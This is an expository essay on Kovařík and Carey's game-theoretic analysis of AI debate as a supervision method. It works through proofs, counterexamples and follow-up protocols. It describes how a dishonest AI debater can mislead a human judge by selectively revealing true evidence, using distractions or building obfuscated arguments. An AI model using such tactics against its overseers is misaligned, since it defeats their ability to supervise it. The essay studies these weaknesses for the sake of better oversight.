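# When AI debate favours the truth: Kovařík and Carey's game-theoretic analysis

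## The debate proposal and the model built to test it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, normally a human, rewards whichever argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI, to address a limit on human feedback. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, when they cannot perform it themselves, as with a simulated robot's backflip, by approving or rejecting what the system does. Neither approach works when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Debate rewards a second system for pointing out such flaws. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they left for experiments to confirm.

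They also drew an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can settle problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof, by checking single answers. Judging a debate between two perfect players lets it settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

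For example, suppose one debater states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of those fall in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent points to that half. The debaters keep halving the disputed range until one number is left, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues called these arguments only analogies because they did not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Theorists have since strengthened the result. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of bits the judge must read need only grow logarithmically with the length of the question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and Chen (2026) designed a protocol in which honesty is a debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does.

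This leaves open what happens when the judge runs out of time before the dispute has narrowed to something checkable. A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, and a convincing answer may be false. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) asked when the most persuasive answer is also the true one. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Kovařík, who also had a post at the Czech Technical University, had tested debate on images earlier that year. They released the paper as a preprint in November 2019. It appeared on 7 February 2020 at SafeAI, a workshop held in New York alongside the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, and they posted a revised version in March 2021. dblp's bibliographic record of the workshop proceedings, *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* (2020), lists it among the poster papers.

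According to the acknowledgements, the Leverhulme Trust supported the work through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, under grant RC-2015-067, and "Research Center for Informatics", a project funded by the Czech education ministry, partly supported Kovařík. He also received a separate $43,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. Habryka (2019), writing up the fund's November 2019 round, described this grant as a year of research funding to let Kovařík move into AI safety after an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute.

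### The debate game

Kovařík and Carey treat debate as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. Game theorists usually predict that players of such a game will reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third, because an opponent can exploit any other strategy. Some zero-sum games have many equilibria, but a player's expected reward is the same in all of them and is called the value of the game.

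Their general model, the debate game, goes like this:

1. A world comes up at random, according to a probability distribution called the prior. Both debaters see the whole of it, along with the question.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same moment.
3. They take turns making arguments until a stopping rule ends the debate.
4. The judge carries out one experiment, which gives some information about the world.
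5. The judge hands out the reward. Each debater receives a number between −1 and 1, and the two numbers add up to zero.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome. A coin flip settles ties.
7. The distance between the outcome and the true answer is the debate error.

Suppose the question is which restaurant to visit tonight. The world then includes everything about the restaurants and the diner's tastes. The error measures how dissatisfied the diner would be with the winning choice. An experiment might compare two restaurants' menus, which is cheaper but less reliable than eating at both.

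The designer of a debate must take as given the possible worlds and their probabilities, the available questions and answers, the measure of error, and the experiments that anyone could perform. The designer then chooses the question and the legal answers, the language of the debate, which arguments a debater may make at each point, when the debate stops, which experiment follows it, and how the reward depends on all this. Software can enforce some of these rules, such as a ban on repeated strings, but only a judge can tell that a debater has rephrased an old point.

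Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the game's rules rather than as a player. The judge helps determine which arguments count and how the debaters are rewarded, so a better judge means the same two debaters are playing a different game. Kovařík and Carey also sketch extensions in which the debaters see only part of the world, or the judge interrupts with questions, but their theorems concern the simpler version.

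The debaters first choose their answers and then argue over them. The argument is a sequential game with no hidden information, like chess, and each debater can work out its value in advance for any pair of answers. A debater can therefore choose an answer by comparing these values, without considering the details of the argument. This reduces the choice of answers to a simple table of payoffs, which is symmetric between the debaters if a coin toss decides who speaks first.

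Kovařík and Carey count a debate as successful, or ε-truth-promoting, in a given world if every dialogue that could occur in any Nash equilibrium ends with an error of at most ε. A debate that meets this condition in every world the prior allows is ε-truth-promoting, or simply truth-promoting if ε is zero. They also define a weaker standard, truth promotion in expectation, which requires only that the average error across worlds and dialogues be at most ε.

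Expected error and worst-case error can differ greatly. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely worlds, and a debate finds the exact truth in ninety-nine of them and an answer with error 1 in the last. Its expected error is 0.01, but its worst-case error is 1. Kovařík and Carey use the worst case by default, which is a strict standard because a debate can fail it in a single improbable world.

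### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey needed a more specific model than "arguments" to prove anything about when truth wins. In their model, feature debate, a world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The idea comes from a small experiment by Irving and colleagues in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. A feature is like the brightness of one pixel. A question asks for the value of some function f of the world, also between 0 and 1. This covers yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes, as well as questions about how likely something is or to what degree it holds. If the actual world is w, the true answer is f(w), and the debate error is the distance between f(w) and the winning answer.

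Each argument consists of revealing the value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet. A debate lasts N rounds, and each debater makes one argument per round, so the judge sees 2N features in all. A coin flip decides who goes first.

The judge knows the prior and handles probabilities without mistakes. After the last argument, the judge's belief is the posterior mean of f, which is the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their prior probabilities. The judge is naive because it ignores how the debaters selected the evidence. Suppose a restaurant has a hundred reviews, ninety of them good, and the debater arguing against it reads out three bad ones. A naive judge revises the estimate as if those three had turned up by chance, without considering that an opponent of the restaurant would read out bad reviews even though most are good. The naive judge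 also infers nothing from the answers the debaters chose, although the debaters can see the whole world.

The reward depends on how close each answer lies to the judge's final belief:

reward = |belief − opponent's answer| − |belief − own answer|

If the judge's final belief is 0.7, a debater who answered 0.8 against an opponent's 0.3 receives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the opponent receives −0.3. The 0.1 penalises the debater for differing from the judge's belief, and adding the opponent's penalty of 0.4 makes the game zero-sum.

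Debaters in this model can only report features truthfully. Kovařík and Carey justify this restriction by noting that the judge can check any single feature, though only one per debate. If a debater misreported a feature, the opponent could point this out, and the judge could then test that feature and punish the lie. Debaters would therefore do better not to lie. This reasoning is sound for claims small enough to settle with one check, but it would not carry over to a sweeping claim that no single observation could refute. Debaters can still mislead the judge by arguing for a false answer and choosing true facts that make it look right.

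### Which answers are optimal

Kovařík and Carey's central tool is a lemma that identifies the best answers to give. It follows from how the debaters are rewarded. If one debater answers 0.8 and the other 0.3, the first gets −0.5 when the judge's final belief is 0.3 or lower. That reward climbs as the belief rises from 0.3 to 0.8, then stays at +0.5. Raising the belief therefore never hurts the debater with the higher answer, and lowering it never hurts the other. The same holds for any two different answers. Once both debaters have answered, their incentives don't depend on where the truth lies.

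Where the belief ends up can depend on who speaks last. Write L for the final belief when the debater pushing it down has the last argument, and U for the final belief when the debater pushing it up has it, with both arguing as well as possible. In symbols, with each "max" or "min" standing for the choice of the next feature:

L = max min … max min (belief)

U = min max … min max (belief)

The range from L to U is the optimal-answer interval, which Kovařík and Carey write as Λ.

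As an invented example, suppose the debaters in a one-round debate can choose among four features, A, B, C and D. The judge's belief ends at 0.6 after seeing A and B, or C and D. It ends at 0.4 after A and C, or B and D, and at 0.5 after any other pair. Whichever feature the first debater picks, the second can choose a reply that takes the belief to 0.6 or one that takes it to 0.4. The last speaker therefore decides which of the two the judge ends at, and Λ = [0.4, 0.6].

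L can never be larger than U. Kovařík and Carey take this from the general inequality that choosing after one's opponent is at least as good as choosing before. That inequality assumes that neither side's choice removes options from the other, but in feature debate each choice does, because no feature may come up twice. The conclusion still holds because the belief depends only on which features the judge has seen, not on who revealed them. In a one-round debate, let i be the best opening for the debater pushing up and j the best opening for the debater pushing down. If i and j differ, a judge who sees both ends with a belief between L and U. If they are the same feature, L is the lowest belief that any pair containing it can produce and U is the highest. Repeating this step backwards from the final round extends the result to longer debates.

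Now let a debater answer x while the opponent answers y, and suppose x is the higher. Half the time this debater speaks last and the belief ends at U; otherwise it ends at L. The expected reward is

½(|U − y| − |U − x|) + ½(|L − y| − |L − x|)

If x is the lower answer, L and U trade places and the sum is unchanged. What matters for each answer is thus its total distance from the two ends of the interval. Write dist(x, Λ) for the distance from x to the nearest point of Λ, which is zero for any x inside. Then

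|L − x| + |U − x| = (U − L) + 2 · dist(x, Λ)

because inside the interval the distances to the two ends add up to its length, and every step outside adds the same amount to both. Put this into the expected reward, for x and for y, and the lengths cancel:

expected reward = dist(y, Λ) − dist(x, Λ)

A debater controls only their own answer, x. Whatever the opponent does, any x outside Λ incurs a penalty and any x inside it incurs none. The optimal answers are therefore exactly those in Λ, which proves the first part of the paper's Lemma 8. This is more than a Nash equilibrium requires, because a debater doesn't need to guess what the opponent will say.

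Suppose Λ is again [0.4, 0.6], debater 1 answers 0.1 and debater 2 answers 0.2. Both answers are too low, but debater 2's is closer. If debater 2 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.6 and debater 2 receives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If debater 1 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.4 and debater 2 receives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Debater 2 therefore expects +0.1, which matches the formula's 0.3 − 0.2. Debater 2 could raise this to 0.3 by switching to any answer between 0.4 and 0.6.

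The proof in the paper's appendix fails on this example. Its equation (5) gives the last speaker's reward as |a − b| − dist(b, Λ), where b is the last speaker's answer and a the opponent's. With debater 2 speaking last, this is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, but the actual reward is +0.1. The equation also fails for some pairs of answers that are not on the same side of Λ. If the last speaker answers 0.8 against an opponent's 0.5, the belief ends at 0.6 and the last speaker loses 0.1, but equation (5) gives a gain of 0.1. The equation holds whenever the last speaker's answer lies inside Λ and generally fails when it lies outside.

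The published version, averaged over the two speaking orders, gives ½ dist(y, Λ) − ½ dist(x, Λ), which is half the correct reward. Halving every reward does not change which answers are best, so the lemma still holds. The result on last-mover advantage that Kovařík and Carey draw from the same equation also holds, because it concerns only answers inside Λ.

The coin flip for speaking order matters. Kovařík and Carey note that if one debater always speaks last, that debater should choose between the two ends of Λ with equal probability, while the opponent should choose answers inside Λ that average to its midpoint. With Λ = [0.4, 0.6], the opponent could answer 0.5 every time and would lose 0.1 on average because it has to speak first.

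The second part of the lemma gives the worst error in a given world. Optimal debaters may settle on any answer in Λ, so the worst error is the distance from the true answer, f(w), to the farther end of the interval. If Λ = [0.4, 0.6] and the true answer is 0.9, the winning answer will be off by between 0.3 and 0.5. If the true answer is 0.5, the winning answer can still be off by 0.1. A feature debate is therefore truth-promoting in a world only if the true answer is the only point in that world's Λ.

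## Questions on which a false answer wins

Kovařík and Carey show in Proposition 9 that a feature debate of N rounds is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features. Each debater makes N arguments, so either can reveal every relevant feature alone. Once the judge has seen those features, the judge's belief equals f(w) and no further argument can change it. The debater pushing the belief up can therefore ensure it ends no lower than f(w), and the debater pushing it down can ensure it ends no higher. This holds whoever speaks last, so L and U both equal f(w), and the true answer is the only optimal one.

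This can fail if the question has N + 1 relevant features. The judge still sees 2N features, which is enough to cover them all, but a debater who benefits from the judge's ignorance can spend all N arguments on irrelevant features. The other debater can then reveal only N of the relevant ones. According to Proposition 10, the error in the worst world can then be 1, the largest possible. On a different question, the average error over all worlds can be 1/2.

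### Unfair questions

Some questions take many arguments to prove one answer and none to support the other. Suppose the question is whether features 1 to K all equal 1. Each feature is an independent fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and in the actual world all K came up 1, so the true answer is yes (1). The debater arguing for it has to reveal all K features, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any of them.

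Each relevant feature that the honest debater reveals doubles the judge's belief, because one fewer unseen coin needs to have landed on 1. After N such features, the belief is 1/2^(K−N). With K = 10 and N = 3, it starts at 1/1024 and ends at 1/128, whoever speaks last. The only optimal answer is then 1/128, and the debate error is 127/128.

With K = N + 1, the judge's belief ends at 1/2, so the error is 1/2 rather than the 1 stated in Proposition 10. Kovařík and Carey offer this coin-flip example in the body of the paper as proof of the worst-case claim. It shows that a debate may need as many rounds as there are relevant features, but not that the error can reach 1. Their appendix shows this with a different prior, under which each feature is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The probability that a given feature is exactly 1 is then zero, so the judge's belief stays at 0 until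 the judge has seen all N + 1 features. If they all equal 1, both debaters answer 0 and the error is exactly 1.

According to the appendix, a continuous question, whose answer changes only gradually as the features change, can give the same result. Its first suggestion, multiplying N + 1 binary features together, just repeats the coin-flip example, with an error of 1/2. Its second is to take N + 1 features spread evenly between 0 and 1 and raise each to a high power m before multiplying. The average of one such power is 1/(m + 1), so in the all-ones world the belief ends at 1/(m + 1). With m = 99 the error is 0.99, and as m grows the error approaches 1 but never reaches it.

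These failures are rare. If even one relevant feature is 0, the debater arguing "no" reveals it and the judge correctly ends at 0. With ten coin flips and three rounds, the debate goes wrong in one of 1,024 worlds, and its expected error is below 0.001. In the continuous version, the bad world has probability zero and counts only because the worst-case standard covers the prior's whole support, which includes any world with other possible worlds arbitrarily close to it.

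### Unstable debates

The second half of Proposition 10 needs a question on which debate produces an error in every world. Kovařík and Carey ask whether the number of 1s among the first K features is odd, a function called parity or xor. If the features are fair coin flips, a single hidden feature is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the judge gives each answer probability 1/2 until all K features have been revealed. With K = N + 1, either debater can keep the judge from seeing all K by never revealing a relevant feature. Both debaters answer 1/2, and since the truth is always 0 or 1, the error is 1/2 in every world.

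If the judge expects most features to be 0, the judge's belief swings instead of staying constant. Suppose three features each have a 0.1 probability of being 1, and all three are in fact 1. The number of 1s is odd, so the true answer is 1.

| Relevant features revealed | Judge's belief that the number of 1s is odd |
|---|---|
| none | 0.244 |
| one | 0.82 |
| two | 0.10 |
| all three | 1 |

After seeing one 1, the judge assumes the other two features are probably 0, which would make the total odd. A second 1 makes the total look even. Each revealed 1 surprises the judge and makes it fairly confident of the opposite of its previous conclusion.

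In a one-round debate the judge sees only two features, so it never sees the third 1. Suppose the debater pushing the belief up has to open. If that debater reveals a relevant feature, the opponent reveals another and the belief drops to 0.10. The debater does better to open with an irrelevant feature. The opponent then does the same, because revealing a relevant one would raise the belief to 0.82. The belief does not change, so L = 0.244. If the debater pushing the belief down opens instead, the other can always reply so that the judge sees exactly one relevant feature, which gives U = 0.82. The optimal-answer interval is [0.244, 0.82]. The true answer lies outside it, so optimal debaters give answers that are wrong by between 0.18 and 0.756.

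### What the speaking order reveals

Suppose the two debaters in this example answer 0.3 and 0.8. If the one who said 0.8 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.82 and that debater gains 0.52 − 0.02 = 0.5. If the one who said 0.3 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.244 and that debater gains 0.5 instead. By Kovařík and Carey's Corollary 11, whenever both answers lie in the optimal interval, the last speaker gains the distance between them. This last-mover advantage can be as large as the width of the interval, which is 0.576 here and grows as 1s become rarer. If each feature has a 0.01 chance of being 1, the interval runs from 0.029 to 0.980. As that chance approaches 0, the interval expands to cover every possible answer.

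Kovařík and Carey give a test that a designer could run without knowing the truth. If swapping the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting, because the worst error is at least half the width of the interval of possible results, wherever the truth lies.

A small advantage proves much less, because the error can be large even when the order makes no difference. In the parity question with fair coins, L and U are both 1/2, so the order makes no difference, yet the error is 1/2. In the ten-feature conjunction, L and U are both 1/128 and the error is nearly 1. The test can also miss a wide interval if both debaters happen to give the same answer, since the distance between their answers is then zero. A designer could avoid this by assigning them answers that are far apart. Human judges complicate the test further because, as Kovařík and Carey note,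 anchoring and framing may favour whoever speaks first.

### Distracting evidence

A dishonest debater can also win by wasting the opponent's time. Suppose someone arguing against a restaurant produces a report that its kitchen failed an inspection. The report is genuine but concerns a previous owner, and showing this takes several more documents. If the judge loses patience before seeing them all, the restaurant looks bad.

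To build this into feature debate, Kovařík and Carey multiply a question f by a function S(x, y) of two further features. S equals 0 if x is 1 and y is not, and 1 otherwise. Here x = 1 represents an unlikely problem, and y = 1 an equally unlikely fix. Every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the judge gives the problem a probability of zero, and adding S does not change the judge's initial belief. If x and y both equal 1 in the actual world, S is 1 and the true answer is the same as before. But if the dishonest debater reveals only x, the judge's belief falls to 0, and the honest debater has to use an argument to reveal y.

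The designer of a question can make the exchange much less even. If answering a distraction means showing that k features all equal 1, the honest debater needs k replies to a single argument. Suppose a five-round debate is about whether three features all equal 1, and they do. The honest debater could normally prove this in three rounds. But if the dishonest debater uses one argument to raise a distraction that takes four replies, the honest debater needs seven arguments and has only five, so the judge ends at 0. Multiplying the question by more functions of this kind adds more distractions.

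### Letting debaters challenge each other

All these examples depend on limiting the debaters to revealing single features. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this his main objection to the model. In the debates that Irving and colleagues had in mind, a debater can make a claim about many features at once, and the opponent can challenge any part of it.

In the earlier ten-feature conjunction, the dishonest debater says that the features are not all 1. The honest debater keeps asking which half contains a 0, as in the prime-counting debate, and after at most four halvings the judge can check the one feature left. That feature is 1, so the dishonest debater loses. The honest debater could shorten the debate by asking straight away which feature is 0, though Shah allowed that this question might count as more complex than the original. Halving also works for parity, because two debaters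 who disagree about the parity of a list must disagree about the parity of at least one half. Against distractions, the honest debater can claim that every problem has a fix and challenge the opponent to name an exception, and then has to refute only that one.

Shah explained the difference using the complexity classes from the original proposal. In feature debate, the judge updates only on the evidence shown, which limits the method to P, the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve alone. With challenges, a short debate follows one path through an exponentially large tree of possible arguments and counterarguments, which lets the judge reach PSPACE. N halvings can still handle only about 2^N features, but that is far more than N.

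Kovařík and Carey themselves called high-level claims critical to the success of debate. In their example, the judge can inspect only one pixel of a photograph. One debater says that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. They make narrower and narrower claims until one of them contradicts an earlier statement or says something that the pixel can settle. To model this, Kovařík and Carey suggested letting debaters make claims about any fact in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. They added that such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation. Shah objected that the judge in this version still seemed only to update on the evidence presented.

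Kovařík agreed that the specific examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other. He had meant them to illustrate general problems, which he expected to recur under other rules with different examples. He argued that for any judge and any set of rules, there is a limit to how much supporting argument a debate can convey, and a true claim that needs more will lose. He couldn't say what such a claim would look like without a particular protocol to examine. He thought it would then matter whether a debater could convince the judge that a question was too hard to explain, without being able to use the same excuse on every question.

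Shah also questioned the standard of success, preferring to ask whether a debate leaves the judge's beliefs more accurate than before. By that standard, the debate on the ten-feature conjunction is a modest success, because the judge's belief rises from 1/1024 to 1/128 when the truth is 1, and the debate on coin-flip parity does no harm. Kovařík replied that the choice of standard depends on what the debate is for. He had in mind someone who starts out unsure, becomes convinced by the debate and acts on its outcome, and who therefore needs the answer to be right.

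They also disagreed about how much the swings in the judge's beliefs matter. Shah thought it reasonable for a judge to be constantly surprised in a very surprising world, and the world with three 1s in the example above has a prior probability of only 0.001. Kovařík accepted this but pointed out that a judge with the wrong prior can be just as unstable in an ordinary world. If each feature is really 1 with probability 0.9 and the judge believes 0.1, the world with three 1s comes up 73% of the time. Shah answered that every method of aligning AI has to assume that the information humans provide is somewhat correct. That is fair as a general point, but it leaves open how large a bias a debate can tolerate, which Kovařík and Carey had listed as a question for future work.

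### When the debaters cannot find the flaw

The halving strategy requires the honest debater to know, at each step, which half contains the false claim. This is easy in feature debate because both debaters see the whole world. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on protocols that use one AI system in place of two debaters, points out that the 2018 proposal likewise assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

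Beth Barnes described in 2020 what happens without that assumption. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can tell which of them is false. For example, the dishonest debater might offer a thousand-step proof of something both debaters know to be untrue. The honest debater knows the proof contains a mistake, but if no step looks wrong and only one is, a step picked at random has a one in a thousand chance of being the mistake. Kovařík had predicted that his problems would return in a new form, and obfuscated arguments fit that prediction well, because the false answer wins when refuting it takes more work than the honest debater can do. In the experiments Barnes reported, such arguments also arose without anyone designing them.

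*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol that avoids this problem by guaranteeing that the honest side can win with little more computation than it would need to answer the question alone. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long that computation is, so people could supervise the drafting of an entire contract by looking at a small, constant number of its sentences. The guarantee also holds for judges who answer with some randomness. But the debaters must write out in full an argument that a human could check, so the protocol loses the main advantage of challenges, which is that debaters can leave out the undisputed parts of an argument.

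Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought the challenges back but changed who makes them. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can still win by giving every subclaim a low probability, because the prover cannot show that any particular probability is wrong.

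An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If every workable argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, since the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Three of the six authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

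Li and colleagues worked out how instability makes lies harder to catch. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the debater must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who checks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If the debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, misdescribing a single paper could change the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues' protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is this sensitive.

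Conjunction and parity are as sensitive as an argument can be. Changing any one of K features reverses the answer to a conjunction when all the features equal 1, and reverses the answer to a parity question whatever their values. Debaters who can see the features can settle either question by halving the set of features about log K times. If the debaters can't reliably check the K facts, an opponent looking for one false statement has only a 1/K chance of picking it. Li and colleagues proved that a protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can't do substantially better on a question whose best breakdown into subclaims is this sensitive.

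## Questions on which a short debate comes close to the truth

A short feature debate fails on conjunction and parity because one unseen feature can overturn everything the judge has learned. Kovařík and Carey also studied two settings in which each argument has a more limited effect. In one, every feature is a separate piece of evidence about a single hidden fact. In the other, an argument reveals only part of a feature, and features further down the list matter less and less.

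### Independent evidence

Suppose the question is whether a restaurant is good. The features are its reviews, and the hidden fact, X, is 1 if the restaurant is good and 0 if it isn't. Even the debaters don't observe X, so the true answer is the probability that X = 1 given all the reviews, which might be 0.3.

Kovařík and Carey assume that the features are independent for anyone who knows X. Someone who knows that a restaurant is good, for example, cannot use one review to predict the next. Conjunction breaks this assumption because someone who knows that two coins did not both land on 1, and then learns that one did, can infer that the other landed on 0.

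Independent evidence is easiest to combine using odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. By Bayes' rule, a review that is twice as likely for a good restaurant as for a bad one doubles the odds of yes, and a second independent review of the same kind doubles them again. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Even odds correspond to log-odds of 0, and positive log-odds favour yes. The strength of an argument is how far it shifts the log-odds, in either direction. With natural logarithms, doubling the odds is a shift of 0.69, and an argument of strength 2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4.

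An argument therefore has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the judge heard before it. The debater pushing the belief up reveals the N strongest arguments for yes, and the other debater reveals the N strongest for no. Neither gains by using up an argument from the opponent's side, because revealing it moves the belief the wrong way. A debater who runs out of useful arguments reveals irrelevant features instead. The judge ends at

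final log-odds = starting log-odds + N strongest for − N strongest against

whoever speaks last. The two ends of the optimal-answer interval coincide, so there is only one optimal answer. This is Kovařík and Carey's Corollary 12, which also requires a limit on how strong any single argument can be.

In the following invented example, the judge starts at even odds and there are four arguments on each side.

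| Round | Strength of argument for | Strength of argument against | Log-odds after the round | Judge's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.85 | 0.30 |

If these are all the relevant features, the true answer is 0.30, and a debate stopped after two rounds favours the wrong side. By Shah's standard the debate is also harmful, because it moves the judge from 0.20 away from the truth to 0.275 away.

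In log-odds, the error is the difference between the evidence each side has not yet presented. After two rounds the yes side has 0.75 left and the no side has 1.9, so the error is 1.15. The debate is accurate when both sides have little evidence left or happen to have similar amounts, and independence alone does not guarantee either condition. Suppose there are three arguments for yes, each of strength 1, and a thousand for no, each of strength 0.01. The true probability of yes is below 0.001, but after three rounds the judge puts it at 0.95, and the no side needs 300 rounds to match the yes side's total of 3.

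Corollary 12 shows that a debate with independent evidence has a single predictable result, which can be far from the truth. It therefore does not establish the claim in Kovařík and Carey's conclusion that such debates are approximately truth-promoting long before the debaters have revealed everything. Elsewhere they acknowledged that the losing debater might still have many weak arguments it has not revealed.

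### Stopping early and bounding the error

If the debaters reveal their strongest arguments first, the judge can work out the most that later arguments could add. A debater whose latest argument had strength s can add at most s in each remaining round. The judge can end the debate once the losing debater can no longer move the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers, because more rounds would not change which answer wins.

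Suppose the debaters answer 0.2 and 0.8 in a four-round debate that starts at even odds. The midpoint of their answers is 0.5, or log-odds of 0. The yes side opens with arguments of strength 2 and 1, and the no side with 0.6 and 0.3. After two rounds the log-odds are 2.1, and the no side can lower them by at most another 0.6, so the judge can stop. In the table's example, the rule never lets the judge stop early, because after the third round the yes side trails by only 0.2 and could still produce an argument of strength 0.5.

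Kovařík and Carey also bound the error for a judge who knows that the answer depends on at most K features. After N rounds the debaters have revealed 2N of them, so at most K − 2N remain. In the worst case, all the remaining features favour the same side, and each is as strong as the weakest argument that side has revealed. The error is therefore at most K − 2N times that strength, for whichever side gives the larger number.

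In the table's example, K = 8 and N = 2. Four features remain, and the weakest revealed arguments have strengths 1 and 1.2, so the bound is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. The actual gap is 1.15. A bound of 4.8 is almost useless to the judge because it allows any probability from about 0.01 to 0.99. After a third round, the bound falls to 2 and the range narrows to 0.10–0.86.

The formula can also give too small a number, because it treats every argument so far as relevant. Suppose eight features have equal strength s, one for yes and seven for no. In two rounds, the yes side reveals its one useful feature and an irrelevant one, while the no side reveals two of its seven. Five relevant features remain, all for no, so the gap is 5s, but the formula gives 4s. Subtracting the number of relevant features the judge has seen, instead of 2N, corrects this.

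Debaters playing optimally need not reveal their strongest arguments first, because only the total matters to them. A debater could save the best argument for last, and the judge might stop too soon. In a debate that runs to the end, the error bound still holds as long as the judge uses the weakest argument each side revealed rather than its last one.

A more serious difficulty is that optimal debaters both give the single optimal answer. They then each receive zero whatever they reveal, so they have no reason to argue well. A designer would have to assign them different answers, as with the speaking-order test. Ending the debate at a random round would then give them a reason to present their strongest arguments first, since they might not get to use them later.

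### Arguments that reveal one digit

Sometimes a single argument can convey only part of a feature, such as the city a person lives in but not the address. Kovařík and Carey model this by writing each feature in binary and letting each argument reveal one digit. For example, 0.75 is 0.11 in binary. The judge learns from the first digit that the feature is at least 0.5, and from the second that it is at least 0.75. Debaters must reveal a feature's digits in order, and each digit halves the range in which the feature can lie.

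Their Proposition 13 covers questions whose answers change only gradually, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Feature 1 has a weight of 1/2, feature 2 has a weight of 1/4, and each later feature has half the weight of the one before. The distance between two worlds is the weighted sum of the differences between their features. A question qualifies if the answers in any two worlds differ by at most L times the distance between them, where L is now a constant rather than the lower end of the optimal-answer interval. Changing feature 1 from 0 to 1 can move the answer by at most L/2, and changing feature 10 can move it by at most L/1024. Infinitely many features may matter, in which case Proposition 9 would not help because it requires enough rounds to reveal every relevant feature.

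The proof relies on either debater being able to narrow down the answer alone. In the first pass, the debater reveals one digit of feature 1. In the second, the debater reveals one more digit of feature 1 and the first digit of feature 2. The third pass adds one digit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After n passes, which take N = n(n+1)/2 rounds, the judge knows n digits of feature 1, n − 1 digits of feature 2, and so on down to one digit of feature n.

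The judge's remaining uncertainty about each of these n features adds at most 1/2^(n+1) to the distance between the actual world and any world the judge still thinks possible, and all the later features together add at most 1/2^n. The total distance is therefore at most (n+2)/2^(n+1). The answer in any such world is within L(n+2)/2^(n+1) of the truth, and so is the judge's average over all such worlds. The opponent cannot prevent this, because extra digits only narrow the possibilities further, so both ends of the optimal-answer interval lie within L(n+2)/2^(n+1) of the truth.

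Proposition 13 states a different bound, L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. To derive it, Kovařík and Carey argue that (n+2)/2^(n+1) is at most 2n/2^(n+1), and that this is at most 1/2^n. The second inequality fails for every n above 1, because 2n/2^(n+1) equals n/2^n, which is then larger than 1/2^n. When n = 1, the first inequality fails because n + 2 is larger than 2n.

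| Rounds, N | Passes, n | Error bound from the proof | Error bound as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75L | 0.5L |
| 10 | 4 | 0.1875L | 0.125L |
| 55 | 10 | 0.0059L | 0.0078L |

For short debates, the published bound is both unproved and false. For a counterexample, let f be w₁/2 + w₂/4 + w₃/8 and so on, where wᵢ is the value of feature i, so that L = 1. The features are independent, and each is almost always just under 1, rarely just under 1/2, and far more rarely 0. Suppose all the features are 0 in the actual world, so the true answer is 0.

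In a one-round debate, the debater pushing the belief down does best by revealing the first digit of feature 1, which is 0. The judge concludes that this feature is probably just under 1/2 and still expects all the others to be just under 1. The opponent reveals a digit of a feature so far down the list that it hardly matters. The judge's final belief is near 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, and the error is 0.75, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 in Proposition 13.

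The same construction works for longer debates. If the features can also be just under 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with each value far rarer than the one before, then every 0 the judge sees lowers the estimate as little as possible. The error after ten rounds is then about 0.1875, so the proof's bound is the best possible for this kind of question.

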